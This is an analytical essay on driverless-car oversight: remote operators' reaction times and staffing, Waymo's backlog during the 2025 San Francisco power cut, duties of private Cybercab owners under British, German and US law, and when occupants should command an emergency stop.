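The first movement of the wheel or pedal is also only the start of a safe response. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds between the alert and the point where the automated system reaches its limit, but some have found that drivers still understand the situation poorly. Liang and colleagues compared the warning periods recommended in various studies with the takeover times in those studies. On average, the recommended period was six seconds longer than the takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 120 metres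 in the full warning period.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier research that faster takeovers are not necessarily safer, and that researchers also need to measure how hard drivers brake and how close they come to other vehicles. Earlier warnings do not always help either, since drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm.

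Many experiments also test people soon after automated driving begins. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology took over nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task. Each alert came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. Someone who stopped driving within the last minute and knows that an alert is coming is far better prepared than a passenger half an hour into a ride.

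People can react much faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people taking over were presumably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road with the controls in front of them, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a passenger in the back seat could react.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a remote supervisor's job. Participants monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards using a visual display, touch signals or both. They reported being more aware of the situation with touch signals, with or without the visual display, and reported no increase in workload. Because these results came from questionnaires, they do not show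 whether participants would have stopped a vehicle sooner.

The finding still supports alerting remote staff rather than relying on them to watch a screen, at least for dangers that the car or another system detects.

### How far the car travels before it brakes

A remote operator sees the road slightly late, and the operator's commands reach the car slightly late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the delays that the companies reported in 2026. Each figure covers only one direction.

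| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 milliseconds | None published |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 milliseconds | None published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | None published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back to the car | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 milliseconds |
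| Aurora and Tesla | None published | None published |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take at least that long. The longest delays matter more for safety, but most are unreported. Tesla's lack of figures is the most serious gap, because its staff may drive the cars remotely. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla's low speed limit reduces the danger from delay, since a car at 10 miles an hour moves only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

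At normal city speeds, a delay in braking can determine whether a car hits someone. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, towards a pedestrian whom its software has not recognised. If an alert occupant with a working stop control takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 21 metres before it begins to brake. If a remote operator who is already watching reacts just as quickly, but the connection adds 250 milliseconds each way, the total delay is two seconds and the car travels about 28 metres.

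Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would then take another 14 metres. If the pedestrian was 38 metres away at the start, the occupant would stop the car about three metres before reaching them, but the remote operator's car would hit them at roughly 25 km/h.

Whether a remote operator is already watching the car matters far more than the transmission delay. If nobody is watching and summoning an operator takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 167 metres before it begins to brake. The summoning accounts for 139 of those metres and the transmission delay for only seven. Markey's staff stress that Waymo's overseas link is slower than its domestic one, but at this speed the difference adds less than three metres for the round trip.

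The companies do not expect remote staff to prevent collisions. Waymo told Markey in a letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average and are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time. Zoox does not require its staff to respond fast enough to prevent a collision either. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

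That design is sensible, because a car that needed a prompt answer from remote staff to avoid a crash would be dangerous whenever the connection failed. It also means that remote staff offer almost no protection if the automated system misses a sudden danger.

### How many cars one person can support

Researchers do not reliably know how many driverless cars one person can supervise, according to *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024). The companies Ottopia and Einride assume ten, while an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall implies about 10,000. Goodall calculated that fewer than 400 remote operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers if each car needed help once every 17,847 kilometres and each case took one to ten minutes.

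The two figures differ so much partly because they describe different jobs. Ten cars might be a plausible load for someone who monitors them all, whereas Goodall's operators only respond to rare requests. His result depends heavily on requests being rare. He bases the distance between requests on Waymo's reports of takeovers, but a car that also sends requests when it could safely proceed would need help much more often.

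Remote driving takes far more staff, because a person can drive only one vehicle at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 0.45 operators per truck, or about one for every two trucks, could complete more than 95 per cent of the planned distance in the usual time. The trucks waited an average of 10 to 15 minutes for an operator. That delay is usually acceptable for freight, but it is too long when a car is blocking an ambulance.

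When one car needs an operator's full attention, that operator also can't supervise the others. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, discusses how many extra staff a control room then needs. In the worst case, every other vehicle in the group might need its own operator. Switching between vehicles also takes time, because the operator has to understand each new scene without the sounds and physical sensations a driver would have.

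A well-designed workstation can help a remote operator. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), 34 people with the professional background that German law requires of technical supervisors tried a prototype in a simulation and rated its usability favourably. These ratings do not establish how many cars one person could safely handle from the workstation.

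Grabbe and colleagues warn that operators can become less reliable when they have too little to do or suddenly have too much. Using general figures on human error, they estimate that a person choosing between possible paths for a car would choose wrongly between 1% and 30% of the time. That range is too wide for planning a control room, but even a 1% error rate would produce many mistakes in a large fleet.

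They also calculate what happens when a service works only if both the car and the operator do. In their example, the car fails every 20 minutes on average and takes five minutes to put right, while the operator fails every 60 minutes. The average time between failures of the whole service is then:

1 ÷ (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes

These numbers are invented, and real robotaxis fail far less often. The service fails more often than the car alone would because the operator can also fail. A person makes the service more reliable only if the car can manage without them and they can correct its mistakes.

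### When the whole fleet needs help at once

Staffing estimates based on average demand work only if the cars need help at different times. If a company runs 1,000 driverless cars in one city, and each sends a request every two hours that takes 30 seconds to answer, just over four operators are busy on average. Eight operators could handle nearly twice that demand, but some cars would still have to wait if more than eight needed help at once.

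Then the traffic lights fail in a district where 300 of the cars are driving. Each car now requests confirmation at every dark junction, and the junctions are two minutes apart. Each car would need an operator for 30 seconds in every two and a half minutes, so the company would need about 60 operators to avoid a backlog. It has eight, who can give only 16 answers a minute. Even if the rest of the fleet needs no help, each of the 300 cars gets an answer about once every 19 minutes, so it drives for two minutes and then waits about 16 for an operator.

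*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* makes a similar calculation for the whole United States. The 2024 paper assumes that each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. On that assumption, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the country. If an emergency produced 147,000 requests at once, each operator would have to help nearly eight cars, and the last cars would wait more than half an hour.

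A company could instead hire enough people for such a surge. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a fleet of driverless taxis with enough operators that demand exceeds their number only one time in a thousand. Even when requests arrived 500 at a time, a fleet of 1,000 cars needed no more than one operator per car. The company would need no more operators than a taxi company needs drivers, but preparing for such large batches could eliminate much of the saving from having no drivers.

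### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

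Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage does not show how long the cars blocked the road before moving.

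The length of the stops mattered for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but the hotline figures are clear evidence that Waymo could not cope with the demand.

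At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the system was overwhelmed that night. If about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide, as in February, each would have had about 12 cars to handle even if all of them had worked only on San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests. The cause matters because extra staff could have shortened the queue but could not have helped a car with no connection.

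Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. More staff might not have solved this problem, because they might have had to release particular cars first to clear the road, which is difficult if the system treats each request in the queue separately.

Since then, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These measures would work well in another power cut but would help less in an emergency that produced a different kind of request.

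Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. It also quotes Koopman, who thinks regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Backup staff would help with the hotline and with cars in dangerous places, but a company could hardly keep enough of them ready to answer every car in a city at once. It also needs a way to get the cars off the road without staff answering each one, and must start early. The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

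### Slow dangers and sudden ones

An alert occupant with a working stop control could prevent harm from dangers that are visible from the seat and take several seconds to develop, such as the car heading for a flooded street or a line of cones. By Slade's account, the car accelerated for roughly 20 seconds on his trip, which would have been ample time to press a button. A passenger who was reading or asleep might also have had time if the noise of the cones had alerted them.

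A remote operator who was already watching could deal with most of the same dangers, but with slightly less time and only if the cameras showed them. An operator who has to be summoned can help only if the danger lasts until they respond. A ten-second response would have been fast enough on Slade's trip, but only if something had alerted the control room when the car first hit the cones. On-call staff are most useful once a car has stopped in a bad place, such as a live traffic lane or the path of an ambulance, and even then they may be too late if hundreds of other cars are waiting for help.

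Neither an occupant nor a remote operator can act in time when a danger appears suddenly. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches the child in about 1.1 seconds. An occupant who reacts in 1.5 seconds would press the stop button after the collision, and a remote operator watching by video would also be too late.

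## How private ownership and ride services change the allocation

An owner in the back of a driverless car cannot react faster than a paying rider. Ownership matters more for tasks before a trip and after a breakdown, such as keeping the car roadworthy, insuring it, deciding whether to use it, and making sure somebody answers when it gets stuck. Companies do almost all of this in a ride service, but when a private person buys the car, each task could fall to the buyer, the manufacturer or a firm the buyer pays.

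### The first driverless cars for private buyers

In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to order the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990. Buyers must also pay for a $299 monthly subscription, which Tesla's email to them described as "required for operation" (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*). Deliveries were due to start in Austin in December. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

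Most Cybercabs will stay in Tesla's own robotaxi fleet. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of engineering, described the first sales as a chance to learn about ownership and fleet management with the cars "in customer hands" (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). The other cars Tesla sells still need a driver who is ready to intervene. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, reports an internal target of the second quarter of 2027 for software that would remove that need. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla had grounds to treat some federal safety standards as not applying to a car without manual controls.

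Tensor, a Silicon Valley company, has announced a Level 4 car for private owners. It has a folding steering wheel, so the owner can also drive it. Tensor (2026) planned to start production this year and to sell the car in the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates. In August, *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (2026) reported that deliveries were due in the second half of the year, and that Tensor had published no figures on mileage, disengagements or safety.

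Tesla's monthly fee includes remote assistance, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk revela los riesgos que limitan la venta de la Cybercab* (2026). Tensor's March announcement describes the car's backup systems but does not name anyone who will monitor the cars or help one that is stuck.

### Who does each task

*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes Tesla's initial sales agreements, and *Cybercab* (Autotypos) adds details about what the subscription covers. The table compares those terms with those of an ordinary ride service and with the British government's plan for private cars, which is still partly undecided.

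| Task | Ride-service car | Privately bought Cybercab | Private car under the British plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | Rider | Owner, within Tesla's service area | Owner or passenger, within the authorised limits |
| Setting the area and conditions | Developer and mobility operator | Tesla | Developer and regulator, through the authorisation |
| Routine maintenance | Mobility operator | Tesla | Owner or licensed operator, depending on the licence |
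| Software updates | Developer or mobility operator | Tesla | Probably the licensed operator at first |
| Insurance | Mobility operator | Owner | Probably the owner |
| Monitoring and remote help | Mobility operator | Tesla | Licensed operator |
| Rescue after a breakdown | Mobility operator | Tesla | Licensed operator |
| Stopping the car during a trip | Rider, by a button; remote staff in some services | Occupant, if owners get the same button as riders; Tesla | Licensed operator, by means that the rules have yet to specify |

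Most of these tasks go to whoever has the equipment and knowledge to do them. An owner can't test whether the software can handle a particular junction in the rain, so Tesla decides where the car may go, starting with parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla can shrink the area without notice, and can restrict or stop a car in bad weather or during an investigation. This lets it respond to a danger across all its cars, as Waymo did when it paused service because of flooded streets. But an owner near the edge of the area could suddenly find that the car will no longer drive to work.

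Tesla also has to rescue stuck Cybercabs, because nobody can climb in and drive them away. Musk said that Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car remotely, and that the tools to let owners free their own cars are unfinished. He called it dangerous to give that ability to just anyone on the internet, Infobae reports. The caution is sensible, since a thief with an owner's phone might otherwise be able to drive the car. But it leaves owners dependent on Tesla's control room, and in an emergency like the San Francisco power cut, they might have to wait in the same queue as the robotaxis.

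Insurance is the exception. Buyers must arrange it themselves, although Tesla's software does all the driving, and Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover such a car. Arranging a policy takes no technical skill, and car owners are used to doing it. However, a careful owner can do little to lower the insured risk, which depends mostly on how well the software drives.

### What an owner owes that a rider does not

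It seems fair to expect more of a driverless car's owner than of a passenger who rides in it for 20 minutes and may never see it again. An owner keeps the car for years, decides every day whether to use it, and may notice a cracked sensor cover or remember that the car drove past some cones on the same road last Tuesday. Slade could not have known anything like that about his Waymo. Owners also get more out of the car, because it is available whenever they want it and might one day earn them money.

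Owning the car does not help a person supervise it once it is moving. An owner asleep in the back does not know that the lane ahead is closed, and an owner who is awake has no more control over a Cybercab than a rider has, because the car has no brake pedal. An owner can therefore have more duties than a rider before the trip without having more during it.

How much more responsibility an owner has depends on which decisions the sale leaves to them. Tesla replaces the tyres, carries out the safety checks and sets the service area, so it would be odd to blame a Cybercab's owner for a worn tyre that Tesla had passed as safe the week before. The owner can still be expected to make the car available for servicing, keep it insured, not tamper with the equipment, and refuse to set off if the car is visibly damaged or displays a fault warning.

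Owners should probably also have a duty to report dangerous driving by their cars. The manufacturer has far more data, but if the system misread the road, the occupant may be the only person who knows. A rider could report it too, but an owner who says nothing and sends the car down the same road the next day knowingly repeats the risk.

### Britain's licensed operator for private cars

Britain's original plan would have given owners much heavier duties. In 2019 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed that the registered keeper of a private driverless car, usually its owner, should insure, maintain and oversee it. Under the proposal, ministers could require keepers to hand these duties to a licensed firm if that proved desirable. Many respondents to the consultation doubted that private individuals had the expertise, especially for oversight, cybersecurity and installing software.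 They also thought the tests for distinguishing a private car from a passenger service were too complex given short leases and peer-to-peer lending.

In December 2020 the commissions reversed their earlier approach and proposed that a licensed operator should supervise and maintain every vehicle travelling without a user-in-charge, whether it was a robotaxi, a private car or a snow plough. Of the 74 respondents who answered, 58 agreed. Several insurers supported the rule only for the short term and expected the government to revisit it once private citizens could use the technology safely.

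The 2020 plan also included a power to transfer some or all of the operator's duties back to the keeper or owner where appropriate. The Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses, records that 45 of 71 respondents agreed, 10 disagreed and 16 gave another answer. Respondents most often thought insurance suitable for transfer, followed by maintenance. Few wanted owners to take over supervision, software updates or cybersecurity.

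The accountancy firm KPMG thought the plan too restrictive. It argued that individuals should be allowed to supervise and maintain their cars themselves, because having to pay a third party would be expensive and could price some people out. The driving technology company Mobileye similarly wanted owning a driverless car to feel like owning any other car, with the operator handling only the technical work.

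Other respondents opposed giving owners more duties. Transport for London asked whether owners would have to prove their competence under a separate scheme, as operators must. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the car industry, struggled to see how an owner could supervise a driverless car remotely. The law firm BLM warned that transferring a duty might shift the liability for it without ensuring that anyone performed it.

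BLM's objection seems to be the strongest of these. An owner who rides in the car cannot supervise it while asleep, and an owner who sends it out empty would need a video link, training and someone to take over while they slept. Giving these owners a legal duty to oversee the car would make it possible to blame them after a crash without making a crash less likely.

KPMG's concern about cost is still serious. At $299 a month, Tesla's subscription would cost $35,880 over ten years, more than the Cybercab, though the fee also covers servicing and tyres. Musk has called the fee too high and would like it nearer $115, according to Autotypos. The commissions expected driverless cars to appeal to people who cannot drive because of age or disability. These buyers may be the least able to take on technical work, and some may also struggle to pay someone else to do it.

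In their 2022 final report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission still recommended a licensed operator for private cars, and left the other duties to be divided in the terms of each licence. The developer would specify what oversight and maintenance the car needed, a government authority would approve the specification, and the operator would have to show how it would provide them. At least in the early stages, the operator might have to install updates and check maintenance as well as provide remote oversight. The terms could change with experience.

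The government has broadly kept to this plan. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport expects a fleet's operator to handle insurance and all other non-driving tasks. With a private car, the operator might manage breakdowns while the owner remains responsible for insurance and roadworthiness.

The boundary between roadworthiness and software could cause trouble, because most owners would notice a cracked mirror but not an outdated program, which may be more dangerous. The department says that owners who fail to install updates might receive less compensation for their own injuries. BLM Law suggested a better arrangement, in which the car installs safety-critical updates automatically and disables self-driving until it has finished, so that a missed update could delay the owner but not endanger anyone.

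### What Germany would ask of a private buyer

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a Level 4 car to maintain the systems it needs to drive itself and to ensure that somebody does the work of the technical supervisor, who answers the car's requests for help. A private buyer would ordinarily become the keeper and take on both duties.

Few buyers could do the supervisor's work. As the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission described the rules in 2022, the supervisor must hold a driving licence for the vehicle, be a qualified engineer or certified technician in a relevant field, and complete the manufacturer's course. A retired teacher who bought the car because her eyesight was failing would meet none of these conditions. Even a qualified owner could not respond to the car while asleep in it.

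In practice a German buyer would probably have to hire a professional firm, much as a British one would have to use a licensed operator. But the British regulator could act directly against an operator that ignored a stuck car, while German law makes the buyer responsible for ensuring that the supervision happens. A German owner who picked a cheap and unreliable firm might therefore have breached a duty too. That gives owners a reason to choose carefully, but choosing is a difficult task for people who cannot judge the quality of a control room.

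### Whom American states treat as the operator

American traffic laws mostly apply to a vehicle's "operator", here meaning the person who must obey the rules of the road. State legislatures have had to decide who that is when a car drives itself. Their answers made little practical difference while companies owned nearly all driverless cars, but they could matter a great deal to a private owner.

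| Law | Who counts as the operator | If an owner sends her own empty car across town |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, statute of 2017 | The owner of the automated driving system, on board or not | Unclear, because she owns the car but perhaps not the driving system |
| Florida, statute of 2019 | The automated driving system itself, while engaged | The system |
| Georgia, statute of 2017 | Includes anyone who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to travel with its system engaged | Probably the owner |
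| California, Vehicle Code | The person in the driver's seat or, if there is none, whoever causes the technology to engage | Probably the owner |

Private sales complicate older laws, such as the Texas law that treats the "owner of the automated driving system" as the operator. Waymo owns both its cars and its driving system, so it is the operator under either reading of that phrase. A Cybercab's buyer owns the car, but Tesla controls the software and can switch it off. A ticket could therefore go to the buyer if the phrase means the owner of the hardware in the car, but should go to Tesla if it means the owner of the software.

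Florida's rule does not hold a sleeping passenger responsible, but a computer cannot pay a fine, so the state needs another rule to hold a person or company responsible. The definitions in Georgia and California identify the person who started the trip, who is easy to find. But that person has no influence over whether the car later runs a red light. California has partly addressed this problem by sending its new notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

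The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, proposed in 2019 that a single "Automated Driving Provider" should be responsible for meeting all the technical and legal requirements. The British commissions saw an advantage in this, because a developer and an operator cannot blame each other if they are the same company. They decided against requiring it because it could give a few large developers a monopoly. Under the American model, a private buyer would benefit from having a single company to complain to.

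None of the four definitions requires anybody to watch the car. Texas requires authorisation only for commercial trips, so a private Cybercab taking its owner to the shops would seem not to need it. If so, the main guarantee that somebody will answer when the car needs help is the owner's contract with Tesla, in which pedestrians whom the car might hit have no say.

### Lending, ride platforms and children

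For now, Cybercab owners cannot use their cars for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorisation. At the December meeting, Musk described a possible arrangement in which owners could add their cars to a driverless fleet, but he gave no launch date, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

Suppose a car carries its owner on weekday mornings and paying strangers for the rest of the week. When it carries strangers, the platform chooses the trips and passengers, so the platform should have the duties of a mobility operator. The owner's share of the fares is a good reason for the owner to contribute to the costs of the service, but it does not make the owner better able to help a passenger who collapses during a late-night trip.

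Maintenance is harder to divide between the owner and the platform. Fifty extra rides a week wear out the brakes and dirty the cabin, and a fault that begins on a Saturday night ride may become dangerous only on the owner's Monday commute. If the owner and the platform each inspected the car only at the start of their own use, each might assume the other had dealt with the problem. One body should therefore keep the maintenance record for the whole week. Tesla could do this easily because it already services the cars, but an independent platform would need access to the manufacturer's data.

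Some platforms only take bookings. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission report that Uber told them the customer-facing platform need not also be the licensed operator. That is reasonable if the platform cannot command the car. But a frightened passenger will probably contact the company whose app is open on their phone. A bookings-only platform should at least have to put that passenger through to the control room at once, and tell passengers before the trip who is overseeing the car.

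Lending the car to a friend raises fewer problems as long as the same firm keeps monitoring it. But Tesla forbids most lending unless the owner rides along, with exceptions it can authorise through its app. This restriction may be stricter than safety requires, since the friend would have no more control than a robotaxi passenger. An owner who lends the car still has to pass on anything only they know, such as that a door sticks.

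A parent might want to send the car to collect a teenager from school. Muller finds that the agreements restrict Cybercab owners' freedom to do this or make it subject to Tesla's approval. The parent knows whether the child will stay buckled in and keep calm if the car stops in a tunnel, which the monitoring firm cannot judge. The parent therefore has a duty to choose a suitable trip, much as when a child travels alone by train. A parent at work cannot see the road or apply the brakes, so the firm has to deal with anything that goes wrong on the way, and it needs to know that the passenger is a child. If the firm calls to say the car has broken down, the parent has a duty to act.

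### When the monitoring stops

A private car may outlast the arrangement for monitoring it. Tesla requires a subscription to operate a Cybercab, so the car stops working if the owner stops paying. Tesla can also suspend the subscription if the owner breaks the terms. Autotypos says that owners get warnings for improper or unsafe use and a week's suspension after the third warning, but that the contract does not specify what behaviour leads to a penalty.

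Immobilising the car protects the public better than letting it drive with nobody to answer its requests. An unmonitored car might run for months, then stop across a junction with no one to move it or speak to the police. Before the cut-off, though, the car should finish its trip and park legally, and the owner should get enough notice to pay or find other transport. A licensed driver could still drive a suspended car that has a steering wheel, such as Tensor's, but a blind person could not use a suspended Cybercab at all. A vague rule about misuse therefore seems too weak a reason to suspend the car for a week.

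If the monitoring firm failed, every car it monitored would lose support at once. Under British law, an owner who then took a driverless trip could commit an offence, because no licensed operator would be overseeing it. The requirement that operators be of good financial standing makes such a failure less likely but does not provide for a replacement. To take over, another firm would need a licence for that type of car, the developer's specifications and a working connection to vehicles it had never handled. If the failed company had also developed the driving system, there might be nobody left to supply software updates.

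The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring each operator to name a substitute and set aside enough money for several months of monitoring. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars to each remote agent on duty, 10,000 private cars would need around 230 agents on duty, and probably fewer because private cars are parked most of the day. A large manufacturer could afford such a reserve, but the requirement might keep small firms out of the market. Without a reserve, owners could be left with cars that still drive well but that nobody is willing or allowed to oversee.

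## When an occupant should command a stop

Even when a control room is fully staffed, an occupant may be the only person who has noticed that the car is heading for danger. An occupant who looks up and sees a person lying in front of the wheels should command a stop. The main argument against making occupants watch the road, that people cannot keep watching for something that almost never happens, does not apply to someone who has already seen the danger.

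A rider who reads a novel throughout the trip would breach a duty to watch, even if nothing went wrong, but could breach a duty to act only by noticing a danger and doing nothing.

### What an occupant can do

There are four main ways for an occupant to try to stop a driverless car, though few cars offer them all.

| Action | What happens next | Main weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the car to pull over | The automated system looks for a place to stop | The car may travel some way first |
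| Press an emergency stop, if there is one | The car brakes at once | It may stop in a live lane or on a railway track |
| Call support | A person answers and may be able to stop the car | Getting an answer takes time |
| Take the controls, if there are any | The occupant drives | The occupant may be unprepared, unlicensed or in the back seat |

Waymo riders can use the car's screen or the app to ask it to pull over. The screen also connects them to support staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Zoox has an "emergency call" button above the passengers, and others on the screen and in the app. These connect the rider to a support representative, who contacts emergency services if necessary. A rider who pressed one in a panic might wrongly expect the car to brake.

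Occupants can rarely take the controls. Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but the company bars riders from the driver's seat. Zoox's robotaxis and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals.

Controls that differ between companies are also hard to use in a hurry. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief near Phoenix, told the Los Angeles Times that firefighters on their way to an emergency cannot be expected to look up how to immobilise each company's car. A passenger on a first ride has even less time to learn the controls.

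### The European and United Nations rules

In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the automated system to give occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre", by which the car brings itself to a safe stop. Occupants must also have a way to get out once the car is stationary.

The occupant only requests the stop, and the system chooses where and how to make it. The system must aim for the safest possible place and brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless the car or its driving system has failed severely. This is much gentler than emergency braking. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 38 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, an alert occupant with an emergency brake could stop the car just in time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h, even if it started braking as soon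 as the occupant pressed the button.

A request to stop is also less useful if the system has misinterpreted its surroundings, because the same system has to find a safe place to stop. The European control is therefore better suited to an occupant who feels ill or smells smoke than to one who sees a hazard the car has not detected.

The regulation almost entirely rules out manual driving in a car designed only to drive itself. If such a car allows it for maintenance or after a safe stop, the car must not exceed 6 km/h while driven manually.

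The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the occupant's stop request unchanged. It mainly added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In one of its tests, a person inside the car intervenes with the driving controls, and the car must respond according to the manufacturer's declared strategy, which need not be to stop.

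In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the resulting regulation as No. 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. It will enter into force in each participating country that has not objected or opted out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

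The United States belongs to a different agreement, whose members may decline to adopt a global regulation if they explain why in writing. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says the draft for that agreement covers the safety of interactions between the user and the automated system, but does not mention a stop control. For now, the stop controls available to American riders depend largely on the company.

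### Five conditions

An occupant has a moral duty to command a stop if all of these conditions hold:

- They know that there is a serious danger.
- They have a working control and enough time to use it.
- They can reasonably expect stopping to be safer than going on.
- They are capable of judging and acting, which usually means being awake, adult and reasonably sober.
- They have no reason to think that someone better placed is already acting.

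An occupant's duty to command a stop rests on the ordinary idea that people should prevent serious harm if they can do so with almost no sacrifice. Pressing a button delays the occupant by a few minutes. The occupant also chose the trip, so they have more reason than a passer-by to protect other people from it.

The condition about time and a working control is hard to dispute, but a control works only if the particular occupant can use it. A blind rider may learn of a danger from people shouting outside but may be unable to use a stop button that appears only on a touchscreen.

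People disagree more about what counts as knowing. An occupant absorbed in a film does not know that the car has entered a closed lane, and is not at fault for not knowing if they have no duty to watch. But if an occupant hears people screaming at the car and turns up the music, it seems right to treat them as if they knew, because they chose not to find out.

The condition about safety is difficult because an occupant cannot be sure what the car has detected. They do not need to be sure. Let *p* be the chance that the car is about to injure someone, *a* the chance that a stop would prevent the injury, and *s* the chance that stopping would itself cause an equally serious one. Stopping is then the safer choice if:

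*p* × *a* > *s*

Suppose a rider on a quiet street thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the car has missed a person ahead, and that stopping would help half the time. The chance that a stop would help is then 2.5 per cent. If stopping there would injure somebody one time in 1,000, the rider should press the button, even though the car is probably behaving correctly. In the fast lane of a freeway with lorries close behind, stopping might carry a risk of several per cent, and the same suspicion would not justify it. These numbers are invented, and riders will not do the calculation, but most can recognise that stopping is more dangerous on a freeway than on a quiet street.

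A rider in the back seat usually cannot tell whether someone better placed is already acting. If a support agent says that they are stopping the car, the rider can reasonably leave it to them. A rider who hears nothing from the control room should not wait, because a remote operator may not be watching. If three friends share the car, each might expect another to press the stop button. Each of them should press it anyway, because pressing it more than once does no harm.

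A rider who took a driverless car because they had been drinking made a good decision, and it would be perverse to hold them to a driver's standard. But drinking impairs people to different degrees, and someone who has had three beers can still see a child in front of the car and press a button. Drinking therefore excuses misjudging an ambiguous scene more than it excuses ignoring an obvious danger.

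### A car creeping towards a crowd

In a summary of their first consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission imagined a car edging forward through pedestrians without detecting a casualty on the ground in its path. Bystanders were shouting at it to stop, and the person in charge inside clearly knew why. The commissions thought it would seem wrong for that person to do nothing.

All five conditions hold here. At 5 km/h, the car takes more than three seconds to cover five metres, so the occupant has time to act, and stopping at that speed is unlikely to hurt anyone. The shouting also makes it unlikely that the car has a good reason to continue.

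The occupant still needs a control that stops the car where it is, because a car told to pull over might drive across the casualty to reach the kerb. Cruise's car made a similar mistake in 2023 when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. An occupant who has only a pull-over button faces a much harder choice, which is a good reason for companies to provide both controls.

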